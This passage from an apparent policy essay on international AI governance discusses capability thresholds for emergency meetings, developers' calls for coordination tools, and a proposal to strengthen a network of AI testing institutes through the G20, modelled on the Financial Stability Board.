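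Governments can hold an emergency meeting without a new institution. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026 and could do so again at short notice. It is harder to agree beforehand what should trigger a meeting and who would supply the evidence.

The Call's idea of a capability threshold depends on consistent testing. If the threshold had been a score of 95 percent on the mathematics test in the Network's pilot, only the American institute's first result would have triggered a meeting, although all three institutes tested the same model. Governments would need to agree on the test, its settings and how many institutes must confirm a result. The Network is the natural group to prepare these rules, whether or not a new body then calls the meeting.

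Companies have also asked for a way to coordinate. In August 2026 leading developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking for technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder, they wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that tools to coordinate across the frontier do not yet exist. They did not ask for a pause, but their statement strengthens the case for planning, because a meeting called after a dangerous result will achieve little if nobody has worked out how several companies could slow down together and check that the others had done so.

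Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress has to wait for a crisis. If so, governments should draft the arrangements now, including a list of contacts, a way to share classified findings and terms for a temporary halt. They may not be willing to adopt them yet, but they would not have to start negotiating during an emergency.

Britain may have the next good opportunity. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He has said little publicly about what it would contain. The G20 includes all six major countries missing from the Call at its launch, as well as every member of the Network except Kenya and Singapore. But it works by consensus, so the United States could block anything that resembled central control of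 AI.

The G20 has strengthened a network of regulators before. In April 2009, after the financial crisis, G20 leaders meeting in London turned the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group of financial authorities, into the Financial Stability Board. They widened the membership to all G20 countries and gave the board a stronger mandate. The board cannot compel its members to do anything, but it coordinates their rules, and members agree to let others review how they apply those rules. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora report that its chair, Andrew Bailey, recently warned G20 finance ministers that many institutions depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers.

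Burnham could propose the same kind of change for the Network, with Kenya and Singapore keeping their seats. Its members would share a permanent secretariat and a budget, regularly review one another's testing, and have a procedure for calling urgent meetings. China would be invited to join, perhaps without access to the most sensitive findings at first. The United States might accept this more readily than a new regulator because it already belongs to the Network and could keep control of its own developers. But because governments would keep that control, the arrangement could not stop a dangerous release that the developer's own government was willing to allow.
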